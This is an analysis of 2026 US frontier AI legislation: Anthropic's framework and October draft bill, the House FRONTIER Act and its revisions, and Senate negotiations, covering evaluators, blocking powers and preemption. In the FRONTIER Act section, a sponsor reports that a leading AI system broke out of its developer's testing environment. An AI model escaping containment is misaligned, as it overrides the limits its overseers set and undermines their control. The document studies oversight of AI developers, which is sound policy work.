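In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI's dangers would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could have burdened companies with low-value requirements and missed the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. When a company fixes its requirements in advance, he writes, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work. A mistake in a statute is harder to correct than one in a company's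 policy, because Congress seldom revisits its laws. For these reasons, he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He wanted disclosure laws to produce the evidence for more precise rules later.

Amodei thinks Claude Mythos Preview supplied that evidence when it found thousands of serious software flaws. This is a good argument about hacking, but a weaker one about biological weapons and AI that acts against its developer's wishes, which the essay treats as dangers that may soon follow. There is somewhat more evidence about biology. Anthropic's safety roadmap describes extra protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though that is the company's assessment of its own models.

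Amodei models the proposed rules on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Frontier models, like airplanes, would go through technical testing, and the government would block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. Anthropic's framework is less strict than this comparison suggests. An aircraft manufacturer must show the FAA that a new design meets published standards before airlines can fly it. The FAA can also ground aircraft already in service, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Anthropic's plan is closer to grounding, because a developer would not need a certificate for each release and the agency would have to show that something was wrong. Amodei leaves room for stricter rules if AI systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

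### Which companies and which risks

The rules would apply to a developer that builds models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earns more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws and matches the EU's. Since models keep passing it, smaller companies would be exempt mainly because of the financial tests. California, New York and Illinois count a company's whole revenue, while Anthropic's proposal would count only its revenue from AI. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has little to sell yet. But a small company that built a model cheaply would be exempt however dangerous the model was. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that lawmakers might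 eventually add a threshold based on capabilities. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

The framework lists four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Anthropic includes the last, which isn't a catastrophe in itself, where it could speed up or worsen one of the other three, for example by producing much better hacking models before anyone has prepared for them. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the state laws and OpenAI's blueprint cover. Anthropic follows SB 53 on how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe.

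In the second half of the framework, Anthropic asks governments to prepare for biological and cyber attacks from any source, because rules for a few developers can't stop an attack that uses a model made by someone else. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen orders and check customers, and governments would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. Anthropic also wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as it does now, each in under seven days.

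### Risk reports and incident reports

Many of the disclosure requirements resemble those in the state laws. Developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, name the corporate officer responsible for it, and certify their compliance every year. They would also have to publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and test results, whenever they released a model for general use that was materially more capable, or less well protected, than their earlier ones.

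The main addition is a public risk report at least every six months. It would describe what the developer's models can do in each of the four risk areas, how someone could use those abilities to cause harm, which safeguards are in place, and how much risk remains. It would cover every model that customers use and any substantially riskier model that only employees use. Anthropic says a reader of the public version should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has all the developer's information. The state laws also require large developers to assess their internal use of models, but developers send the summaries of those assessments to state officials.

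Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The definition is broader than those in the state laws and OpenAI's June proposal because it covers the theft of a covered model's weights, even if the model is unreleased and nobody gets hurt. The deadline is much looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and Anthropic did not include a shorter one for emergencies, although all three states have one. A developer could therefore wait 15 days before telling the government that someone had stolen a model capable of advanced hacking.

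### An evaluator free to publish

Each covered developer would have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of the risk report, stating whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of any of the four risks.

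The developer could stop the evaluator from disclosing confidential details, such as a model's architecture or size, but generally could not restrict anything else the evaluator published, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. This evaluation would be a much stronger check than the annual audit in Illinois, which examines whether the company followed the law and its own framework. The evaluator under Anthropic's proposal would assess whether the models are as safe as the company claims.

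A company that picks its own evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping." To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning. Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay for the evaluations, and evaluators' staff might have to wait before taking jobs at companies they had examined.

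Random assignment would probably help most, since the company would no longer choose its evaluator. The common fund matters because there are only roughly five frontier developers, so an evaluator that offended one of them could lose a fifth of its market. But Anthropic offers these measures as possibilities. It would require only that evaluators certify their independence and have no financial interest in the developer, and neither requirement would stop an evaluator from being lenient in the hope of repeat business.

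### How the blocking power would work

Whatever else lawmakers decide, Anthropic recommends that an agency be able to seek fines from developers that skip evaluations, publish no safety framework or fail to report incidents. The fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. Anthropic's framework does not specify a percentage of revenue. A 1% fine, for example, would be $200 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, compared with the $1 million maximum for a first violation under the state laws.

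On blocking, Anthropic is less definite and sets out "possible approaches". An agency would start by reviewing the system cards, risk reports and independent evaluations. It would look for one of four violations:

1. The developer failed to complete or publish a required system card, risk report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not sufficiently independent or qualified.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
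4. The risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that the developer's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with their safeguards.

If the agency found a violation, it could seek a fine for deploying models with inadequately controlled risks. It could also seek to bar the developer from deploying more covered models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek restrictions on models already in use.

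Anthropic lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue and let a court impose the remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could act at once, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Lawmakers could also allow the agency to act only on the four violations, not on its own view of a model's danger. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and a developer that thought it had been singled out would have a fast route to court.

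Read literally, the proposal would do more to block a developer's next model than to keep a dangerous one from being released. The fourth violation concerns models "as deployed", the ban applies to "further" models, and the proposal does not require the evaluator to finish before a launch. An evaluator might discover a serious danger months after the public had started using a model, and if the developer had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies. Congress could fix this by requiring a completed evaluation before a developer releases any model materially more capable than its last one.

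Limiting the agency's discretion also has a drawback. If government testers used classified information about weapons to find a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed, the agency could not act on that finding under the narrow version. It would instead have to argue that the evaluator was unqualified or had been denied access, which might not be true.

Anthropic tells policymakers that they can mix these options, begin with a lighter approach, and strengthen it as models and evaluators improve. Its phrase "block or deter" also allows for a lighter law, since large fines would still deter developers even if the government had no power to stop a model. Amodei's essay is firmer, but if Congress adopted only the fines, it could fairly claim to have followed part of the plan.

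The power would also do little to restrict how AI companies train their models. Amadori, of the advocacy group ControlAI, objected that the world needs to restrict the development of powerful AI rather than its deployment. Anthropic has since accepted that policymakers may need to address the pace of development directly, and has promised to publish either a proposal or its reasons for not having one by January 15, 2027.

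### State laws and liability

Anthropic asked Congress not to override state law unless it passes a regime that matches or exceeds the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law would displace state law only for functions Congress expressly took over, such as catastrophic-risk testing or the licensing of evaluators. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor. Anthropic's public summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with the essay, calls this approach "surgical". Trump had been urging Congress to supersede state AI rules, and *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) noted that the company would need his support to get its plan through Washington.

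This condition fits poorly with the invitation to start with a lighter law. A law without the power to block models would not match the framework's strongest measures, so by Anthropic's test Congress would have to leave the state laws in place until it added that power. OpenAI's preemption plan has no such test.

Anthropic also did not ask for a liability shield. Complying with the federal rules would not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption that it had met its duties under state law. Someone harmed by a model could still sue, though a jury might treat the developer's compliance as some evidence of care. The only legal protections Anthropic requested are for sharing information about threats and defenses with competitors and the government, which antitrust law might otherwise discourage.

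Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, set almost identical terms for preemption and liability in August. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI also objected that no existing proposal required developers' safety practices to be adequate. This is accurate about the minimum requirements of Anthropic's framework, but slightly unfair to Anthropic, which included an optional provision, the fourth violation, that would penalize a company for deploying a model with too much remaining risk.

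### The draft bill of October

Members of Congress wanted to see the framework as legislation. Anthropic gave a confidential draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained it in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson confirmed that the bill represented the framework's proposals. The draft settled several questions that the June document had left open, mostly in ways that gave the government less power.

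The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The figures come from California law, where they help define the risks a company must plan for. The proposal would use them to set when the government may intervene. Requiring the risk to be imminent would limit this power further. A model that could help a terrorist group build a biological weapon over the next year is extremely dangerous, but a court might not consider the danger imminent.

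To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. Courts normally give an agency's technical findings some weight, so blocking a model would be harder than blocking a product in most regulated industries. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission may matter less than it appears, because a court that had found an imminent risk of mass casualties would hardly ignore it.

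The provisions on evaluators were a clearer step back. Evaluators would register with Commerce but could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had warned about this in June and suggested remedies, but the draft did little to prevent it. One useful provision would require an evaluator that found an imminent risk to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

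The draft would have overridden the three state frontier laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. It fell well short of Anthropic's condition for preemption, but Hashim credited it with good rules on company security and ways of handling automated AI research and models that escape containment.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied publicly within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company would revise the preemption language to leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds. He defended the use of courts, comparing it to emergency action on workplace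 safety, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison was wrong because a frontier model could cause irreversible harm. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterward. Anthropic's June framework had already included a version of this, the provisional order that lapses without a court's approval. Such an order seems better than either an unlimited order or a full lawsuit before the government can act, as long as the court has only a few days to rule.

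### Could officials misuse the power?

A president could use a blocking power to punish a company that had offended him or to help its competitor. Anthropic faced this risk itself two days after the framework appeared, when the Commerce Department forced two of its models off the market. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the department's order a "standardless export letter". He noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's break with the company.

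Rozenshtein argued that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should give it meaningful standards and a defined process rather than deny it the power. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, written by opponents of licensing, warned that the June order might lead to something far worse than a formal licensing system. By August, ARI (2026) was describing the administration as regularly preventing releases based on unspecified criteria. The public record supports that description better for June and early July than for the weeks after.

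Under Anthropic's proposed safeguards, the department would have needed an evaluator's finding or another listed violation to act in June. It would also have had to defend its case in court, and could not have ignored similar models from other companies. But Cimino said the draft bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, so an official who disliked the new process could still use the old one. To get the full benefit of the safeguards, Congress would have to make the statute the only way to block a model on these grounds, or put similar limits on export orders.

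Courts are also little help against quiet pressure, such as the request that led OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Requiring officials to publish every request to delay a model would address such pressure more directly than judicial review does.

### Can evaluations carry legal weight?

Anthropic concedes that model evaluation is a young discipline and that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Khan, writing about OpenAI's blueprint, noted that even hacking and weapons capabilities lack agreed methods of evaluation, and Anthropic's list covers most of the same capabilities. If two competent evaluators can reach opposite conclusions about one model, a court will struggle to justify an order based on either one's findings.

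Three of the four violations mostly avoid this difficulty. An agency can check whether a risk report exists, who paid the evaluator and how long the evaluator had access to the model without settling any scientific question. Enforcing those rules early would also improve the evaluations. The fourth requires a judgment about danger, which is easiest when the evidence is clear, such as a working attack on a hospital network. Evaluators don't yet agree on what would count as evidence of danger from loss of control or automated research, so the case for starting with disclosure and fines is much stronger for those risks.

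When tests are inconclusive, Anthropic's plan would leave a model on the market because the agency must show a violation. Aircraft rules are stricter. The manufacturer must show that its design is safe, so an airplane stays grounded if the tests leave doubt. Amodei's comparison with the FAA therefore supports requiring developers to show that their models are safe, at least for the few models that could contribute to irreversible harm.

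Anthropic and ARI also differ on who should evaluate models in the first few years. Anthropic would start with private evaluators, whom the government could later supplement or replace. ARI would have the government do the work first and hand it to approved private firms as they matured, with officials always able to step in when those firms failed. ARI's order looks more practical, because CAISI already has staff, access to classified information and more than 40 completed evaluations, while Anthropic's private evaluators would have six months to prepare. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

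## The House bills: from the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft AI bill on June 4, 2026, two days after OpenAI published its blueprint and six days before Anthropic published its framework. In July they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Trahan announced a further revision in November, after her party had won the House. Each new version would give the federal government more power over developers and displace less state law.

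### The June draft

The 269-page Great American AI Act covered much more than frontier models. It had sections on AI lessons in schools, liquid cooling for data centers and the use of AI to impersonate federal officials. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the sponsors took many of its provisions from existing bipartisan bills.

The sponsors borrowed their main thresholds from the states. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and reports on their models' risks, and would hire a licensed "independent verification organization", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The verifier would check whether the developer had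 followed the law and, unlike the annual audit in Illinois, judge whether its safeguards were good enough. Audits would take place twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Each violation could cost a developer up to $1 million per day.

The draft would have put CAISI into law and authorized $300 million for it. That is $100 million a year, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). CAISI could have paid technical experts above the normal federal scale, and it would have licensed the verifiers and read their reports. But for its own work on secure AI development, it would have relied on those reports and "publicly available or voluntarily provided information." OpenAI asked for more government testing than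 that, since its blueprint would make CAISI's evaluations compulsory.

In return for these duties, developers would get a three-year freeze on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not on laws about their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the freeze would cover a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another law on watermarks. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that a federal version would replace them.

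### Who objected to the draft

Most of the criticism was about the freeze. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, Tech Times reported, and the consumer group Public Citizen called it a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Some Republicans also objected, including Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, who called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The White House wanted preemption but had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

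Charlie Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". He thought Congress should not pass it as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The sponsors made both changes over the next seven weeks.

### How the July bill changed the draft

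Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill leaves out schools, data centers and most other subjects, as well as CAISI, which Obernolte was trying to establish through a separate bill. The House Science Committee had approved that bill in June, according to *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the FRONTIER Act's regulations, receive reports and license verifiers.

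| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and has more than $50 million in annual revenue | Trains such a model, whatever its revenue |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Very large developer | No such tier | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
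| Incident reports due | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| Federal whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State laws displaced | Laws on model development, for three years | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. Because spending now counts, a company could no longer stay out of the large tier just by earning less than $500 million. But a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold almost nothing would still be in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's proposal avoids this problem by covering companies that meet either a revenue test or a spending test.

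The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. Congress would have to pass another law to lower them. This is a strange choice, because the same section would require the Under Secretary to take account of more efficient algorithms and chips, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold.

### Reports, audits and the registry

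Developers in every tier would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they released it. If a release was confidential for security reasons, the developer could send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.

They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike the state laws, the bill counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. It also covers unreleased models. The sponsors dropped a provision in the June draft that counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, which could have required a report for every successful jailbreak.

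Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, said in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that a leading AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors". The bill would probably have required the developer to report the escape as a loss of control, although it does not define that term. But a report would come only after any damage had been done. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add rules on containing models and was pushing for a committee vote in September.

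Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow it. These requirements resemble Illinois law. The main difference is that the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, whereas the states let each company decide what its framework requires. The penalty of up to $1 million would also apply to each day of a violation, so a developer that ignored the law for 30 days could owe $30 million, thirty times the states' maximum for a first violation.

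The registry would be the first federal list of frontier developers. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement that named its main owners, which for a private company means anyone with a stake of 5% or more. As in New York, the filing would not be a license. Companies would pay a fee to cover the cost of the registry, and a penalty of $10,000 for each day they operated without a current statement. The government would publish the list of companies.

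The July bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that employees would have no way to report a violation. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, and an employee could use that channel. But many violations, such as a false statement in a safety report, involve no incident, and the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee for making a report. California's protections for AI whistleblowers would probably survive because they fall outside the subjects on which the bill preempts state law.

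### Licensed verifiers

Only very large developers would need an independent verification organization. To get a license, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its tests and methods and how it would keep up with the technology. It would then have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would examine models that only employees use as well as those on sale.

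At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. If new information later showed that a favorable finding was wrong, the verifier would have to tell the government within a week.

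Under the bill's unusual standard, a verifier passes a developer if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a pandemic that killed ten million people, an expected loss of 10,000 lives. If the model also seemed likely to save 20,000 lives through faster drug research, a verifier that simply multiplied probability by magnitude would have to pass it. Many people would not accept that gamble, especially if they bore the risk and someone else got the drugs. The bill lets verifiers decide how to treat a small chance of an enormous loss, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

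A developer would still choose and pay its own verifier, which creates the danger of evaluator shopping that Anthropic described in June. To limit this danger, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, and would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safe. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take the work without that immunity, because a single lawsuit after a disaster could bankrupt them, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to fear except losing its license.

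The bill also left an enforcement gap when a safety report was bad but there was no emergency. It set penalties for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, but none for failing the verifier's safety test. Regulations would have had to say when corrective action was mandatory, which might have closed some of the gap. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay comparing the June and July texts, makes a similar criticism, that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events.

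### What the Commerce Secretary could do in an emergency

On the first day, the Secretary could, without court approval, order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a frontier model. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The Secretary would need only a preliminary determination that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would not have to wait for a technical assessment. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step by explaining in writing that there was no time.

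The Secretary could issue a narrow order, for example one that cuts off a single group of users or allows a model to stay in use only with certain safeguards. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. Penalties for violations could reach $10 million per day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

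Review would then follow a fixed schedule:

- The Secretary must send Congress a copy of the order within 3 days.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Commerce Department holds the hearing itself, must share the information it relied on, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary cannot issue another like it unless the facts have materially changed.
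- To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings before the provisional one lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

The deadlines put pressure on the government, since an official who delayed the hearing would risk losing the order. But no court could suspend a provisional order unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. Commerce's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, and under this bill the same restrictions could have begun and ended before any judge could review the evidence. The only orders and decisions the Secretary would have to publish are final orders, their renewals and decisions to lift an order, so a provisional order that expired might never become public.

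Once an order was final, the developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The model would stay restricted during the challenge unless the court decided otherwise. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but would not make its own judgment of the danger. Anthropic's October draft would have required a court to decide every question afresh before the government could stop a model.

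The definition of the danger also favors the government. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. So the disaster itself doesn't have to be close, which probably makes this test easier to meet than the one in Anthropic's October draft. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but the Secretary could make a good argument from the wording.

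The sponsors tried to make this process the only way to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a model by other means if that risk was a substantial reason for doing so, and a developer could sue to stop an official who tried. This would limit improvised interventions like those of June, but it leaves a large loophole. An official could cite export law and foreign military intelligence, as Commerce did then, and argue that the limit did not apply.

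### What the July bill would do to state law

The July bill displaces state law in three areas, all limited to catastrophic risk: what developers must disclose, who must audit or evaluate them, and which incidents they must report. States could keep general consumer and civil rights law, rules on how businesses use AI, protections for children, and conditions on their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as ones the bill would displace. The bill would also have barred Massachusetts from requiring the independent testing that its Senate voted for the next day.

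This is much narrower than the June freeze, which covered any law on model development. But the July version has no end date, while the June freeze would have expired after three years. The text also bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and a court might read "new" to mean that existing laws survive, though the sponsors evidently did not intend that.

The more serious problem is that state laws would end before the federal requirements replaced them. Nothing in the bill delays preemption, so it would override state laws on enactment, while developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks. Verifiers would come later still, because very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first is licensed. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force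 until the federal replacements were ready. Khan had made the same criticism of OpenAI's blueprint.

State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement, since they could choose to receive developers' reports and sue for federal penalties. This partly answers Mowshowitz's worry that a friendly administration would ignore violations. But a state's case would have to stop if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, so a federal official who wanted to protect a company could file a case and settle it cheaply.

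Despite these problems, many policy groups liked the bill. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of comments published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". A sponsor's office picks favorable comments, but Bullock had opposed the June draft, and several others in the collection asked for further changes. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the bill for leaving most of the industry alone. Bullock also thought such a bill would be hard to pass, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed this one as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. That month Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, which Trahan's office announced in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

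### The two plans of November 19

Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The update made four main changes.

The government could issue corrective orders, which address a gap in the July bill. Under that bill, officials could read that a company's safeguards were inadequate but had no clear power to act until the risk was imminent. Officials might also be more willing to order a company to fix a specific weakness, since that is a much smaller step than shutting down a model.

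An Office of AI Security would carry out the law. The July bill had created an Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, but no office to do the work.

The government would assign evaluators to developers, which should do more to prevent evaluator shopping than any rule on conflicts of interest. This will work only if there are enough qualified evaluators. If there are only one or two, the government would have little choice, and a developer could reasonably complain about being assigned a bad one.

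The last change would make the federal rules a floor and let stronger state laws stand. Trahan had accepted preemption in a Republican-controlled House, but Democrats had since won a majority starting in January, so she probably had less need to compromise. The change also removes most of the timing problem, because states could keep enforcing stronger laws while the federal system was getting started. However, a developer could face a federal evaluation and a different one in Massachusetts, the duplication that companies wanted Congress to end.

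Beyer, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The outline closely resembles Trahan's revision in all these respects. Its emergency test sounds stricter than the July bill's "present or impending" risk, though the difference will depend on the final definitions.

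Maloy's support may matter more than the bill's details because she is a Republican. Trump wants Congress to override state AI laws, so a bill with a federal floor will need Republicans like her to pass the current House or to survive a veto in the next one. Maloy said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice and working with the committees in charge. The two plans have enough in common for their sponsors to merge them.

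### What the companies said, and what they got

OpenAI's Chris Lehane gave the FRONTIER Act its clearest support from a developer on September 15, when he endorsed its independent audits. He did so two months before Trahan revised the bill, so his endorsement doesn't show that OpenAI accepts corrective orders or a federal floor.

The July bill included several of OpenAI's June requests: annual audits, reports of stolen weights, protection of unreleased models, and preemption limited to frontier safety risks. It omitted OpenAI's central request, mandatory testing by CAISI before release. It also gave the Commerce Secretary the power to stop models, although OpenAI had wanted the government's evaluators to have no such role. OpenAI could still accept the bill more easily than licensing, because a developer would not need permission to release a model and could expect an order to stop one only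 in an extreme case.

The July bill includes the legal power to block dangerous models that Anthropic had asked for in June, including the provisional order it had suggested for emergencies. The bill also requires outside experts to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, as Anthropic had requested. But its compute threshold is ten times higher than Anthropic's, and it would have developers publish the experts' reports, whereas Anthropic wanted evaluators to publish their own.

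In its confidential October draft, Anthropic asked for less than the House bill already contained, most clearly on government licensing of evaluators. In November, Trahan took up the idea of having the government assign evaluators, which Anthropic had suggested in June.

These matches do not prove that the companies wrote any of the text. The June draft has the same date as OpenAI's blueprint, so the sponsors had written it before the blueprint came out. Both also drew on the same state laws. Trahan's office credits the July changes to seven weeks of feedback from many groups, and Bullock and other critics outside the industry had wanted the narrower preemption.

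Other technology companies also had a reason to want a federal law after the midterms. On November 5, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Two weeks later, both House plans offered such standards, but without the single national rule that developers had hoped to get in exchange. This was a particular loss for OpenAI, which had sought preemption since March 2025.

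## The Senate negotiations: a duty of care, power to block models, and preemption

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would require AI developers to take reasonable precautions against catastrophe, let the government block unsafe models, and stop states from enforcing some of their own AI laws. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people who knew about the talks thought no other AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027.

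AI companies and advocacy groups commented on the draft, but the senators did not release it to the public. Most of what is known about it comes from congressional aides and lobbyists who spoke to Reuters while the senators were still changing the terms.

### What the draft contained

The bill would have applied only to the most advanced models. Developers would have had to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The Commerce Secretary could have asked a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps and sent government auditors to test its products (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

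The government could also have blocked the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could have challenged that decision in federal court. The senators had not settled how much power officials would have. It would have mattered a great deal whether the model stayed off the market during the case. The House's FRONTIER Act would normally keep it off the market, while Anthropic's October draft would have required the government to win in court before blocking a release.

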